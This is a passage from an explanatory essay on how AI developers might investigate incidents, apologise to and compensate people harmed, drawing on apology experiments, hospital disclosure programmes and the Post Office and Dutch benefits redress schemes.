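The US National Transportation Safety Board, a public investigator, puts the facts it gathers in a public file and publishes its conclusion about the probable cause separately. US law bars people from using that conclusion as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so families learn what the investigators think and the court still decides for itself who was at fault. A private company can't create this protection by contract, so lawmakers would have to extend it to AI incidents.

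### Questions and drafts

The people harmed should be able to influence an investigation before it starts. The developer can send them a draft scope and ask what is missing. The Kenwood families might ask when officials cancelled the alert, who received the cancellation, and whether anyone at Omnilert had warned the school about false alarms. The families' liaison can collect these questions. The developer should also pay for an independent expert, since few families can judge answers about detection thresholds on their own.

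The investigators should list every question and mark each as answered, partly answered or refused, with reasons. In England and Wales, families have stronger rights at an inquest, a coroner's public inquiry into a death, where they can see the evidence and question witnesses. A private investigation could copy this by letting families question an engineer or manager at a recorded meeting.

Companies routinely see drafts. OpenAI commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of a draft by Wijk and colleagues, as well as on redactions, and they made some changes. People harmed should see the draft at the same time as the company and have the same amount of time to respond, perhaps three weeks. They should be allowed to show it to a lawyer, an adviser or close family. They can correct mistakes that the company wouldn't notice, such as the claim that officers "briefly spoke to" boys they had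 handcuffed. Neither side should have a veto, and the final report should list the changes each side requested and which ones the investigators accepted.

Any duty to keep the draft report confidential should end when the report is published, and nobody should have to give up a legal claim to read the draft. If an incident harmed thousands of people, the group can choose a few members to read the full draft while the investigators publish a summary for comment. Victims of fake sexual images need more privacy, so each should see only the passages about their own case, and the investigators should ask them before including any detail that could identify them.

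## Apologising

Once investigators have established what happened, the developer knows what it has to apologise for. Yet AI companies' statements after an incident seldom commit them to a remedy or to reform, as Xiao and colleagues observe. Psychologists, economists and public relations researchers have run many experiments on what makes an apology succeed, and these offer useful guidance on wording. But the experiments usually define success as a stranger trusting the wrongdoer again or a customer continuing to spend, rather than as helping the person harmed.

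### Six components of an apology

*An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) tested six components of an apology that earlier research had identified. In the imagined examples below, the speech vendor in the hospital case apologises to a patient whose sepsis treatment started late.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Expression of regret | "We are sorry that your treatment came too late." |
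| Explanation | "Our update misheard some medical terms when doctors spoke with certain accents." |
| Acknowledgement of responsibility | "We released it without testing those accents, and that was our fault." |
| Declaration of repentance | "We will not release another update without that test." |
| Offer of repair | "We will pay for your rehabilitation." |
| Request for forgiveness | "We ask you to forgive us." |

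Participants imagined hiring an accountant who had filed an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. Some read that the accountant had not known the rules, others that the error was deliberate. In one study, 333 adults read definitions of one, three or all six components of an apology and rated how effective, credible and adequate an apology containing them would be. In another, 422 students rated apologies written the way someone might say them.

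The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* reports that apologies with more components got better ratings. The researchers concluded that if an apology could include only one, it should be an acknowledgement of responsibility. An explanation and an offer of repair were the next most important, and a request for forgiveness mattered least. After the Kenwood search, Omnilert expressed regret, one of the weaker components, but rejected responsibility by saying that its process had worked as intended.

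The exact ranking is less certain than the importance of responsibility. The participants played the new employer, and the client with the wrong tax return would probably care more about an offer of repair. The participants also only imagined the situation. De Cremer and colleagues found in 2011 that people react less warmly to a real apology than they expect to, so the ratings are probably too high.

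### Mistakes and dishonesty

Participants in the Lewicki study rated apologies for ignorance of the tax rules more highly than apologies for deliberate misfiling. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues had already used almost the same story to compare apology with denial in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). They showed 200 students a filmed job interview in which the recruiter mentioned the accusation. The candidate either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

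An apology generally worked better than a denial when the candidate was accused of ignorance, a competence failure, but a denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate misfiling, an integrity failure. In the second case, students who heard the denial thought she was more honest, were more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility.

Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge skill and honesty. An apology combines an admission with a promise to do better. People tend to excuse one poor performance, because skilled people have bad days, and to treat one excellent performance as proof of ability. With honesty, they give more weight to the bad act. Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, so one honest act proves little, while a single fraud seems to reveal someone's character. After a competence failure, the admission therefore does little damage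 and the promise is believable. After an integrity failure, the admission does serious damage, and the promise is unconvincing because a dishonest person would make it too.

A vendor whose detector mistakes a bag of crisps for a gun can apologise and later point to a more accurate detector. But customers may suspect that a vendor that hid its false-alarm rate is now reporting honestly only out of self-interest, so it has no equivalent way to prove that it has changed.

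Later experiments with organisations only partly agree. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) used a company accused of corruption. Denial made the company seem more honest and caring than apology did, even when the evidence against it was strong, and it did no worse on people's willingness to trust the company. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 people, who found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame. This helped to restore trust, but the apology also placed responsibility on the organisation, which reduced trust.

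### Why a company should not deny a true charge

These results could tempt a guilty company to lie. Kim and colleagues tested this danger with another 444 students, who also read an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. Trust generally fell when the ruling contradicted what she had said. But when the misfiling was deliberate, students trusted a candidate proven to have lied about as much, on most measures, as one who had confessed at once. The researchers call this irrational and urge managers to reward honesty more.

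Regaining trust is the wrong goal for a company that doesn't deserve it. A school that believes a vendor's false denial will keep using the faulty detector, so its pupils are worse off than if the vendor had lost the contract. The false denial also wrongs the people already harmed, because it implies that they are mistaken or lying and leaves them to prove their case without the company's records. The experiments could not detect this harm because they included no victims.

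Lying is also riskier for an AI developer than for an imaginary accountant. System logs, former staff and lawsuits can expose the lie, and the consequences can go well beyond lower trust ratings. Cruise, for example, paid a criminal fine for a false report about its robotaxi. But some lies will never come out, so a company should be honest mainly because it owes honesty to the people it harmed.

A company can fairly deny a false charge. In the experiment, apologising for something the candidate hadn't done also reduced trust. A developer that doesn't yet know whether a charge is true should say so and give a date for its answer.

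Companies can also mislead people in how they describe a failure. Kim and colleagues used the same tax return in every version of their study and changed only the reason for the error. A developer that ignored internal warnings has a strong incentive to call the result a "bug" and apologise for a mistake, because people forgive mistakes more easily. Readers of an apology should therefore check whether it explains what the company knew beforehand.

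### The Uber experiment

The largest experiment on apologies measured what people did rather than what they said. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) followed 1.5 million US riders for 84 days after an Uber trip that was among the 5% most delayed in its city, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, riders received one of seven emails or no email.

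Uber apologised in six of the emails. In the basic apology, it said the trip had taken longer than estimated. In the "status" apology, it admitted that its estimate was wrong, and in the "commitment" apology, it promised that it was working hard on reliable arrival times. Half of the apologies came with a $5 coupon, and the seventh email contained only the coupon. The table shows how riders' spending, minus the cost of coupons, differed from that of riders who received nothing.

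| Email | After 7 days, no coupon | After 7 days, with coupon | After 56 days, no coupon | After 56 days, with coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | +1.5% | −0.8% | +1.1% |
| Status apology | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.6% | +1.1% |
| Commitment apology | −0.2% | +0.8% | −1.6% | −0.5% |
| No apology | baseline | +1.5% | baseline | +0.5% |

In a study of Uber riders, apologies without a coupon had no reliable benefit. In the first week, a coupon worked as well without an apology as with one. After eight weeks, riders who had received a promise but no coupon were spending less than riders who had heard nothing from Uber. Differences of less than about one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

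A separate analysis found that riders spent 5–10% less after a late trip, so the best emails recovered less than a third of the loss. Only about 30% of riders opened the emails, which may explain why the wording made so little difference.

The coupon seems to have worked partly because it followed a failure. In another Uber experiment, $5 promotions sent at random times reduced spending after subtracting their cost. The comparison is imperfect because riders could use those promotions more than once. But Via, a rival company, also found that coupons worked after a bad ride but not at random times, and that an apology without a coupon had no significant effect.

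Uber apologised again to some riders after a second and third late trip. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2%. A second apology made no detectable difference, compared with riders who had two late trips but only one apology. A third apology with a coupon reduced spending and the number of trips, compared with riders who had three late trips but only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues conclude that riders treat an apology as a promise and punish the company for breaking it.

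Three of the four researchers worked at Uber. The harm they studied was only a late arrival, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a family would react to a payment after a death. Its finding on repeated apologies may apply more widely, because each new failure gives people more reason to doubt the last promise.

### Why an apology has to cost something

The emails tested a signalling model that Benjamin Ho, one of the researchers, had published in 2012. Customers see the failure but can't see directly whether the company is careful or careless, and either kind can fail. They learn something new from an apology only if careful companies are more likely to make one.

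Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and customers think there is a 50% chance that its developer is careful. Convincing them that it is careful would earn a careful developer $15 million, because they would stay for years, but a careless one only $6 million, because its next failure would drive them away.

- If an apology is a press statement that costs almost nothing, both kinds of developer will issue one. Customers learn nothing and still believe there is a 50% chance that the developer is careful.
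- If an apology includes $10 million of repairs and outside testing, only the careful developer will make it. Customers who see the apology can be sure that the developer is careful.
- If an apology costs $20 million, neither developer will make it, so silence tells customers nothing.

In practice, some careless developers apologise and some careful ones don't. Suppose 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones pay the $10 million to apologise. If 50 of 100 developers are careful, 40 careful and 10 careless ones apologise. An apology then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%.

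A company can sacrifice something other than money when it apologises. Ho's team describes two such sacrifices in VoxEU. If the company makes a promise, customers will hold it to a higher standard, and if it admits incompetence, it damages its reputation for that kind of work. An AI developer could make similar sacrifices by publishing the warnings its staff received, or by letting an outsider test the repaired system and publish the result.

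The model is about what customers can infer from an apology and leaves out what victims receive. A developer could signal good faith by spending $10 million on full-page newspaper advertisements without helping anyone it harmed. It should spend the money on things that help them, such as treatment or repairs. The amount also has to be significant for that developer, since $10 million would be weak evidence of good faith from a company that earns billions.

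Money can also make an apology less effective. Halperin and colleagues discuss a study by Abeler and others of an online auction site, in which an apology persuaded more customers to withdraw a bad rating than a cash offer did. The seller offered the cash in exchange for withdrawing the rating, so customers may have seen it as a bribe. Victims could easily see a payment that depends on their silence the same way.

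### Disasters, share prices and AI failures

In Gilbert, James and Shogren's *Corporate Apology for Environmental Damage* (2017), participants read about a company that caused an oil spill and then apologised fully, partially or not at all. The company had a good environmental record, a bad one or none. VoxEU cites this study as evidence that apologies can backfire when people think they are insincere, which is a reason not to apologise without accepting responsibility.

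Investors may reward companies for avoiding responsibility. *Sorry Doesn't Cut It, or Does It?* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2023) examined share prices after companies apologised for major chemical disasters between 1985 and 2017. On average, the apologies had no significant effect. But companies that blamed others consistently gained value, while those that admitted mistakes tended to lose value in the longer term. Investors may expect large payments after an admission, so a fall in the share price doesn't show that the apology was a mistake. But a board focused on the share price will be under pressure to approve a worse apology that blames others.

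A company's choice of response to a crisis matters less to its reputation than many public relations advisers suggest. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined the results of studies of Coombs's crisis communication theory. According to *From Messaging to Behavioral Strategy* (2022), it found that a company's reputation suffered badly when people held the company responsible for a crisis, and that the company's response improved it only slightly. This is a good reason for companies to focus on preventing harm.

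Experiments on AI failures have mostly tested what protects the company. Choi presented people with a crisis over a biased AI system, in which the company apologised, made an excuse or denied the problem. Denial did worst, but apology and excuse did not differ significantly, according to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*. But Coombs recommends excuses mainly after accidents, and an apology when people hold the company largely responsible. Also, only the apology in Choi's experiment promised changes.

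In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025), 586 Americans saw a news report about an airline's faulty chatbot, followed by a statement in which the airline blamed its customers. Some versions of the statement also expressed sympathy for them. When the news report had blamed the airline, the chatbot or its developer, adding sympathy raised the airline's reputation from 3.46 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. The study did not test an apology that accepted responsibility. The result shows that kind words can hide an evasion of responsibility, so people judging a statement should check who it blames before considering its tone.

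Companies that let an AI system write the apology may get a worse response. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* found that readers reacted with more negative emotion to AI-written apologies than to human ones, though a warm tone reduced the difference. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* describes an experiment in which people found a crisis message more credible when they thought a person had written it. Whether the message gave information, sympathy or an apology made no difference.

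A chatbot's own apology may make a conversation easier, but it doesn't commit the developer to anything, so someone the chatbot has harmed still needs to hear from the company. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies from chatbots and generally preferred those that explained the error.

### Who judged these apologies

The people judging the apologies had usually lost nothing.

| Study | Who judged | What had happened to them | What the researchers measured |
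|---|---|---|---|
| Lewicki and colleagues | 755 adults and students | Nothing; they imagined hiring someone | Ratings of the apology |
| Kim and colleagues | 644 students | Nothing; they imagined hiring someone | Trust and willingness to hire |
| Halperin and colleagues | 1.5 million riders | They arrived late | Spending and trips over 12 weeks |
| Fan and colleagues | Investors | A company they could invest in had caused a disaster | Share prices |
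| Jimenez Barreto and colleagues | 586 US adults | Nothing; they read a news report | Sympathy for the company and its reputation |

None of these studies followed an injured or bereaved person to find out whether an apology helped, and none checked whether the company behaved better afterwards. Researchers could learn more by interviewing families a few months after a company's apology and again a year later, and asking whether they have learned what they wanted to know, whether the company has kept its promises, and whether they wish it had never written to them.

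The Uber result could mislead a developer into treating money as the best apology for any harm. O'Neill (2017) points out in *The price of an apology* that communities facing environmental damage often protest when a company offers to pay for harm it has yet to cause, because they don't accept that money can make the wrong acceptable. They may also protest when a company fails to pay for damage already done. These reactions are consistent, because a company that pays beforehand is buying permission, while one that pays afterwards is acknowledging a debt. A developer should therefore make clear that it is paying for a wrong it admits, not for the right to continue.

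### Can a company be sorry?

Companies can't feel remorse. A chief executive may feel it, but may have had nothing to do with the decision or may leave the following year. Sincerity can also be staged. *Organizational Apologies*, a law review article on BP's conduct after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, notes that organisations can choose spokespeople who are good at appearing sincere and regretful. BP's chief executive at the time, Tony Hayward, was probably sincere when he told an interviewer, "I want my life back", but the remark didn't help the company.

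This objection is right about feelings, but most of an apology doesn't depend on them. Of the six components that Lewicki and colleagues tested, only regret clearly requires a feeling. A company can explain what happened, accept responsibility, offer repair and promise to change, just as it can sign a contract or plead guilty in court. It is therefore better to judge a corporate apology as a public commitment, by asking whether the board authorised it, whether it is specific enough to break, and who will notice if the company breaks it. *Why Saying "I'm Sorry" Isn't Good Enough* argues that an ethical corporate apology has to do more than restore the company's image.

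An apology that makes a commitment, rather than only expressing a feeling, can also bind the next chief executive. It would also acknowledge that the Kenwood students did nothing wrong, whereas an ordinary contract can promise them money without conceding this.

Even when an apology is treated as a commitment, a person still needs to deliver it. A family may want to hear from whoever approved the release or ignored the warning, and that person can feel regret. The Conversation (2024) advises that a senior figure such as the chief executive should deliver an apology, because their authority makes it more believable. A chief executive can also approve what the apology promises. A letter from a chief executive, such as the one OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge, should be judged by what it commits the company to.

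### Rewriting a vague apology

Suppose the company that made the benefits tool sends this to the cleaner who lost four months of housing support:

> We are aware of an issue that may have affected a small number of applicants. We take accuracy extremely seriously and regret any inconvenience this may have caused. We have taken steps to address the matter and remain committed to continuous improvement.

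It could apply to almost any failure by almost any company. It doesn't say what went wrong, "may have" casts doubt on a harm the company has already confirmed, and "inconvenience" is an insulting word for four months of debt. Nobody could ever show that the company had broken its promise. The chief executive could write this instead:

> On 4 March our program read your monthly pay as weekly pay, so the city refused you housing support, and you went four months without money you were entitled to. Your payslip was correct, and the mistake was ours. We could have prevented it. Last November our own tests showed that the program misread one handwritten payslip in nine. I decided to sell it without a warning, because adding one would have delayed the launch. That was wrong, and I am sorry. The city has paid your arrears, loan interest and late fees, and we are repaying the city. If you lost anything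 else because of the refusal, you can call Daniel Osei on the number below. He will give you an answer within two weeks, and you do not have to sign anything. Since 7 July the program has sent every handwritten payslip to a member of the city's staff. A tester chosen by the city will check this in October, and we will send you the result, good or bad. You do not need to reply to this letter.

In the letter, the company promises one change and a test in October, so the cleaner can find out whether it kept its word. It does not promise that nothing like this will ever happen again, since no software company could keep that promise. It also does not ask for her forgiveness, because that would be asking her to do something for the company.

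The second paragraph is the hardest to write because it admits an integrity failure. If Kim and colleagues are right, strangers who read it will trust the company less than if the company had blamed a technical error. The company's lawyers will probably want to remove it, although apology laws in some places keep certain admissions out of court. But the cleaner needs it to decide whether to accept the company's offer or sue, and the city needs it to decide whether to buy from the company again.

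The company should not quote the letter publicly without her permission. If the same error affected thousands of people, the company can use its records to give each person the dates and amounts, instead of saying they "may" have been harmed when it knows they were.

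## Whether admitting fault increases legal costs

Lawyers often advise a company to express sympathy after an incident but admit nothing. The chief executive's letter to the cleaner, which admits that the company sold its program without warning of a known weakness, would alarm most of them. In a US lawsuit, the other side can use a party's own statements as evidence, so the cleaner and other people whose payslips the program misread could use the letter against the company.

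Liability insurance gives companies another reason not to admit fault. Many policies forbid the company to admit liability or promise payment without the insurer's consent, and an insurer may refuse to cover a company that does. Lawyers Weekly's *Managing dispute communications across the board and beyond* warns that late or informal notice to an insurer can also put cover at risk. It advises companies listed in Australia to keep admissions out of investor announcements.

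Most of the evidence on whether silence saves money comes from hospitals, whose lawyers gave them the same advice for decades.

### How hospitals combine disclosure with payment

Some hospitals have replaced silence with a **communication-and-resolution programme**, a standing procedure for telling patients about harm and offering to pay when poor care caused it. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, describe the version that two Massachusetts hospital systems use:

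1. **Early disclosure.** Staff alert the hospital's risk managers, and someone tells the patient what the hospital knows so far. The clinicians involved get coaching and support.
2. **Investigation.** The hospital finds out why the harm happened. It considers payment if the harm was at least temporarily severe, medical care caused it, and that care fell below the accepted standard. The insurer then makes its own review.
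3. **Explanation.** The hospital and insurer present the findings to the patient, usually in person. They tell the patient beforehand that a lawyer may attend.
4. **Apology.** The apology depends on the findings, so the hospital admits an error only if it made one.
5. **Offer of payment.** If the case meets the criteria, the hospital offers money without waiting for a claim. If not, it may still waive a bill as a gesture of goodwill.

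The hospital also tells its safety staff what it has learned. Under a similar programme at the University of Michigan, if a hospital finds no error, it explains why and contests any lawsuit.

### The Michigan study

The University of Michigan Health System began admitting errors and offering compensation in July 2001. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, analysed 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007. The first three rows of the table compare the period before July 2001 with the period after February 2003, when the programme was fully running. The other rows compare the periods before and after July 2001.

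| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Claims without a lawsuit a month, per 100,000 | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Liability costs fell by 59% as a share of the health system's revenue, with similar falls in legal fees and payments to patients. Most of the improvement came from fewer lawsuits. The fall in claims that didn't involve a lawsuit was small enough to be due to chance. Staff also became more willing to report problems, filing 15,186 reports in the 2007 financial year, up from 2,660 in 2001.

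The share of closed claims that ended in payment also fell, from 50.5% to 42.8%, but this is harder to interpret. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that safer care may have prevented injuries, honest explanations may have satisfied some patients, or the hospital may have stopped settling weak claims. But a hospital could also save money by persuading injured people to accept too little, and the study did not measure whether the offers were fair.

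A before-and-after study can't separate a programme's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Claims against doctors fell across Michigan between 2000 and 2007, and the health system being studied was also improving safety. The state capped damages for pain and suffering in 1994 and began requiring patients to give notice before suing. Those rules applied throughout the study period, so they could explain the change only if their effect grew over time.

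The health system's actuaries had predicted a steady rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison with another hospital. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that a hospital can disclose errors and offer payment without increasing its liability costs. The health system also owned its insurer and employed most of its doctors, so it could adopt the programme more easily than most hospitals.

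### The Massachusetts studies

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) examined the outcomes of adverse events at hospitals that had adopted the five-step programme. Medical Economics (2026) reports that there were nearly 1,000 events. About 91% did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment for those that did was $75,000. Only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. The hospitals therefore seldom had to pay anyone as a result of being open, although the 5% is hard to interpret without a figure for similar hospitals that had no programme.

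Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) added that comparison in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*. They found better trends in new claims and defence costs at some of the four hospitals they studied, and worse trends at none.

LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims*, argue that the 2018 data don't show that the programme improved the trend in defence costs. At one of the large hospitals, the trend improved by a statistically significant 0.131 after the programme began. The trend at the comparison hospitals improved by 0.058, which was not quite significant, and the 2018 researchers treated it as zero. The right test is whether the two improvements differ. The gap of 0.073 had a standard error of 0.064, so it could easily be chance.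 Costs at the two groups of hospitals had also been moving differently before the programme.

LeCraw and colleagues also found that compensation costs at that hospital tripled, relative to the comparison hospitals, as soon as the programme began. They worked from published tables without the underlying data, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The hospital may have started paying people it would previously have ignored, which is the programme's purpose, but those payments would still have raised its costs. The Massachusetts researchers have since said that they did not intend their analysis to be causal, which also weakens their reassurance that openness carries no financial penalty.

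LeCraw and her co-authors do not oppose these programmes. LeCraw led a study of one at the Erlanger hospital system in Tennessee, where claims fell by 66% and defence costs by 51% (Insurance Journal, 2018). That was another before-and-after comparison. *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a stronger Tennessee study from 2025, which compared a hospital with the rest of the state and found that claims fell by 42% and defence costs by 58%. It also describes a 2026 review in which lawsuits, costs and settlements either fell or stayed the same, though the evidence was limited. A full programme probably doesn't increase a hospital's legal costs much in the long run, but whether it saves money is less certain.

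### Why protecting the apology is not enough

Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia have apology laws, which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. The laws are meant to encourage doctors to apologise more and patients to sue less.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *“Sorry” Is Never Enough*, studied the effect of apology laws using a malpractice insurer's records from 2004 to 2011, which covered about 90% of US physicians in one unnamed specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for physicians who performed surgery. For the others, the number of claims did not change, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit and average payouts more than doubled, according to Newswise. Only about 360 of the roughly 9,000 physicians (4%) had a claim, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

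*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* notes that Ho and Liu found malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws. But they used a national database that lists only claims ending in payment, so they could not tell whether the laws led to more lawsuits overall. McMichael (2020), in *Insuring Apologies*, later found that the laws increased doctors' insurance premiums by 10–16%, which supports the view that apology laws raise legal costs.

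The difference between surgeons and other doctors suggests an explanation. A patient with a surgical sponge left inside them knows that someone made a mistake. A patient whose illness gets worse may not know whether a doctor missed a symptom until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still get the medical records and hire an expert. If the doctor apologises without offering payment, a lawsuit may be the patient's only way to get compensation. A full programme gives the patient the same information along with an investigation and an offer.

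Most apology laws also cover too little. According to *Evidence shows apology laws are largely ineffective*, they usually protect an expression of regret but not the disclosure of an error. A doctor who follows legal advice will therefore apologize but leave out the explanation, which patients need most.

McMichael and colleagues advise doctors to apologise only as part of a programme. This is sensible advice for limiting costs, but it means some patients will never learn that they have a valid claim. Engstrom (2019), writing in Jotwell, estimates that only 2–3% of people hurt by medical error ever seek compensation. Hospitals that stay silent save money largely because most injured patients never seek compensation. If lawsuits increase after an honest apology, the reason may be that more people are claiming what a hospital owes them.

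### How programmes fail

Many hospitals adopt a programme without changing whom they pay. Mello and colleagues describe five New York City hospitals that improved their reporting and their conversations with patients, but offered compensation in only one in six cases where substandard care had caused harm. They mostly paid in "slam-dunk" cases, where the error was obvious, the harm was serious and the family complained. In all other cases, their insurers preferred to wait for a formal demand, which favours patients who can find a lawyer.

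Six facilities in Washington State put only 30 events through their programme in 20 months, and only one reported any change in how it compensated patients. Their leaders supported the programme but were busy with budget cuts and a new records system. Engstrom warns that a hospital can also be selectively open, following the procedure only in some cases or telling patients only part of what it found.

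The Massachusetts hospitals did better partly because they had written rules for who qualified, which made it harder for managers to avoid an expensive decision. Full-time project managers followed up on overdue decisions, and risk managers met the insurer's staff every week. State law also helped by requiring hospitals to disclose errors and patients to wait 180 days before suing.

### Applying the hospital results to AI developers

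The hospital evidence is most useful for AI incidents that seriously harm a few identifiable people, such as the Kenwood search. It is much less reassuring when a system harms thousands. Hospitals save money mainly by avoiding lawsuits, and the average lawsuit cost more than $400,000 before Michigan's programme. Someone who lost $2,000 because of a faulty benefits tool will probably never sue, and may not know that a program was involved.

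Suppose the tool cost 10,000 people $2,000 each.

- If the company stays silent and 3% of them claim, at $10,000 each including legal fees, it pays $3 million.
- If it tells everyone and 60% accept full repayment, at $2,100 each including administration, it pays $12.6 million.
- If it stays silent and a class action wins full repayment for everyone, it pays $20 million plus perhaps $4 million in legal fees.

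On these figures, openness is cheaper only if the chance of a class action is above about 46%. Terms of use that prohibit class actions could lower that chance when the people harmed are the company's own users. A developer therefore can't promise its board that openness will save money. Its best reply to the lawyers is that most of the $9.6 million it would save by staying silent is money it owes to people it harmed. Calculating and delivering so many payments is a separate problem.

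Causation is also harder to establish. A hospital can compare a patient's records with an accepted standard of care, but there is no equally settled standard for how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user, and a suicide usually has several causes. A developer can still admit its own conduct without conceding that it caused a particular death. For example, it could say that managers released the model even though it had failed its safety test, and let a court or an independent assessor decide whether the failure caused the death. This is consistent with Michigan's practice of admitting only the errors it had found.

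Trust between doctor and patient may explain part of the hospitals' success. Staff at the smaller Massachusetts hospitals said patients learned to trust a single contact person. The victim of a deepfake has no such relationship with the developer and will probably receive a letter from a stranger. In a 2025 study that Lesaca describes, the severity of the harm strongly affected whether people considered suing, while a written apology made little difference. A developer should therefore not expect a well-written letter to prevent lawsuits. A named liaison could earn some of the same trust, but nobody has tested whether that reduces claims against an AI company.

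Insurance may be the easiest obstacle to deal with in advance. The University of Michigan's health system could admit errors freely because it had its own insurer. A developer with an outside insurer should agree in writing, before any incident, that it may state facts, apologise and pay for urgent help without losing cover. Ontario law already prevents an apology from voiding insurance or being used in court as evidence of fault. Most US apology laws apply only to medical care, so a developer in the US would depend on its insurance contract.

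*Securities rules* affect the timing of an admission more than its content. A listed developer may have to tell investors quickly about an incident large enough to affect its share price, so it should prepare its letters to victims at the same time. Both should contain the same facts, because a company that admits a serious failure to victims while telling investors the incident was minor may face a second set of lawsuits.

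Selective payment is likely to be a worse problem with AI developers, because few of the people harmed can see how the company treated the others. The one-in-six figure for New York is available only because outside researchers compared the hospitals' offers with their own findings of fault. A developer could let an outside auditor make the same comparison and publish how many people qualified for payment, how many received an offer, and how many of those had a lawyer.

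## Paying compensation

A developer that compensates people has to decide who qualifies, what they must prove and how much they get. Governments run most of the large redress schemes, and two of the biggest, for British postmasters and for Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefits, followed failures involving software. Both governments offered flat sums to speed up payment, yet many of the worst-affected people still waited years.

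### The Post Office Horizon schemes

From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, a non-AI accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the system made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the postmasters who ran the branches personally liable. Hundreds faced prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting. In 2019 the Post Office settled a lawsuit by 555 postmasters for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left only about £12 million for the claimants. Ministers later accepted that this compensation was inadequate.

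There are now several schemes. The table shows their position, using figures from the UK business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

| Scheme | Who it is for | Fixed sum | Full claims | Settled | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Postmasters who had to cover false shortfalls | £75,000 | 14,609 | 12,260 | £1,026m |
| Shortfall appeals | People who dispute a Shortfall offer | None | 120 | 26 | £17m |
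| Group Litigation Order scheme | Members of the 2019 lawsuit who were not convicted | £75,000 | 486 | 457 | £235m |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions have been quashed | £600,000 | 535 | 505 | £319m |

Including a scheme that has since closed, compensation in the Post Office scandal totalled about £1,666 million, paid to more than 13,300 people. By late October the total had passed £1.7 billion, and 87% of claims had been settled (Lloyd 2026, *Post Office scandal*). People who were wrongly prosecuted have until summer 2027 to apply.

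Official waiting times leave out the time it takes to complete a claim. In the three smaller schemes, between 88% and 94% of claimants got a first offer within 40 working days after their claim was complete. But of the 527 appellants who had passed the eligibility check, only 120 had a complete claim. In the Shortfall Scheme, claims that need full assessment take 450 days on average, according to Beyond the Vote's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026), a summary of a report by MPs.

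Fujitsu accepted a moral obligation and promised in January 2024 to contribute to redress, but it had paid nothing when the MPs reported in March 2026. Its auditor said, in a document published by the UK Parliament, that the accounts only disclosed a possible liability because the amount could not be reliably estimated. A minister told the House of Lords that the figure would be set after the public inquiry's final volume (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026)). The government was still negotiating in July, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* (2026). A Computer Weekly headline of 11 November, listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, suggested a resolution "very soon". In the meantime, taxpayers are covering Fujitsu's share. A contract between a developer and a deployer could prevent such a delay by requiring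 an interim payment as soon as an investigator confirms that the software was at fault.

### The Dutch childcare benefits recovery

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefits, often over small paperwork mistakes. A risk model trained on past cases helped choose which claims to check and used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

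In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every wronged parent after a quick check. Parents who had lost more could ask for a full assessment, and then claim any remaining losses through a separate committee. About 69,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, when applications closed. By 2025 the recovery agency had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The law gave it at most a year for a full assessment, but many parents waited longer, and claims for further losses often took years more. The government first expected the recovery to cost about €500 million, and the estimate has since risen to many times that.

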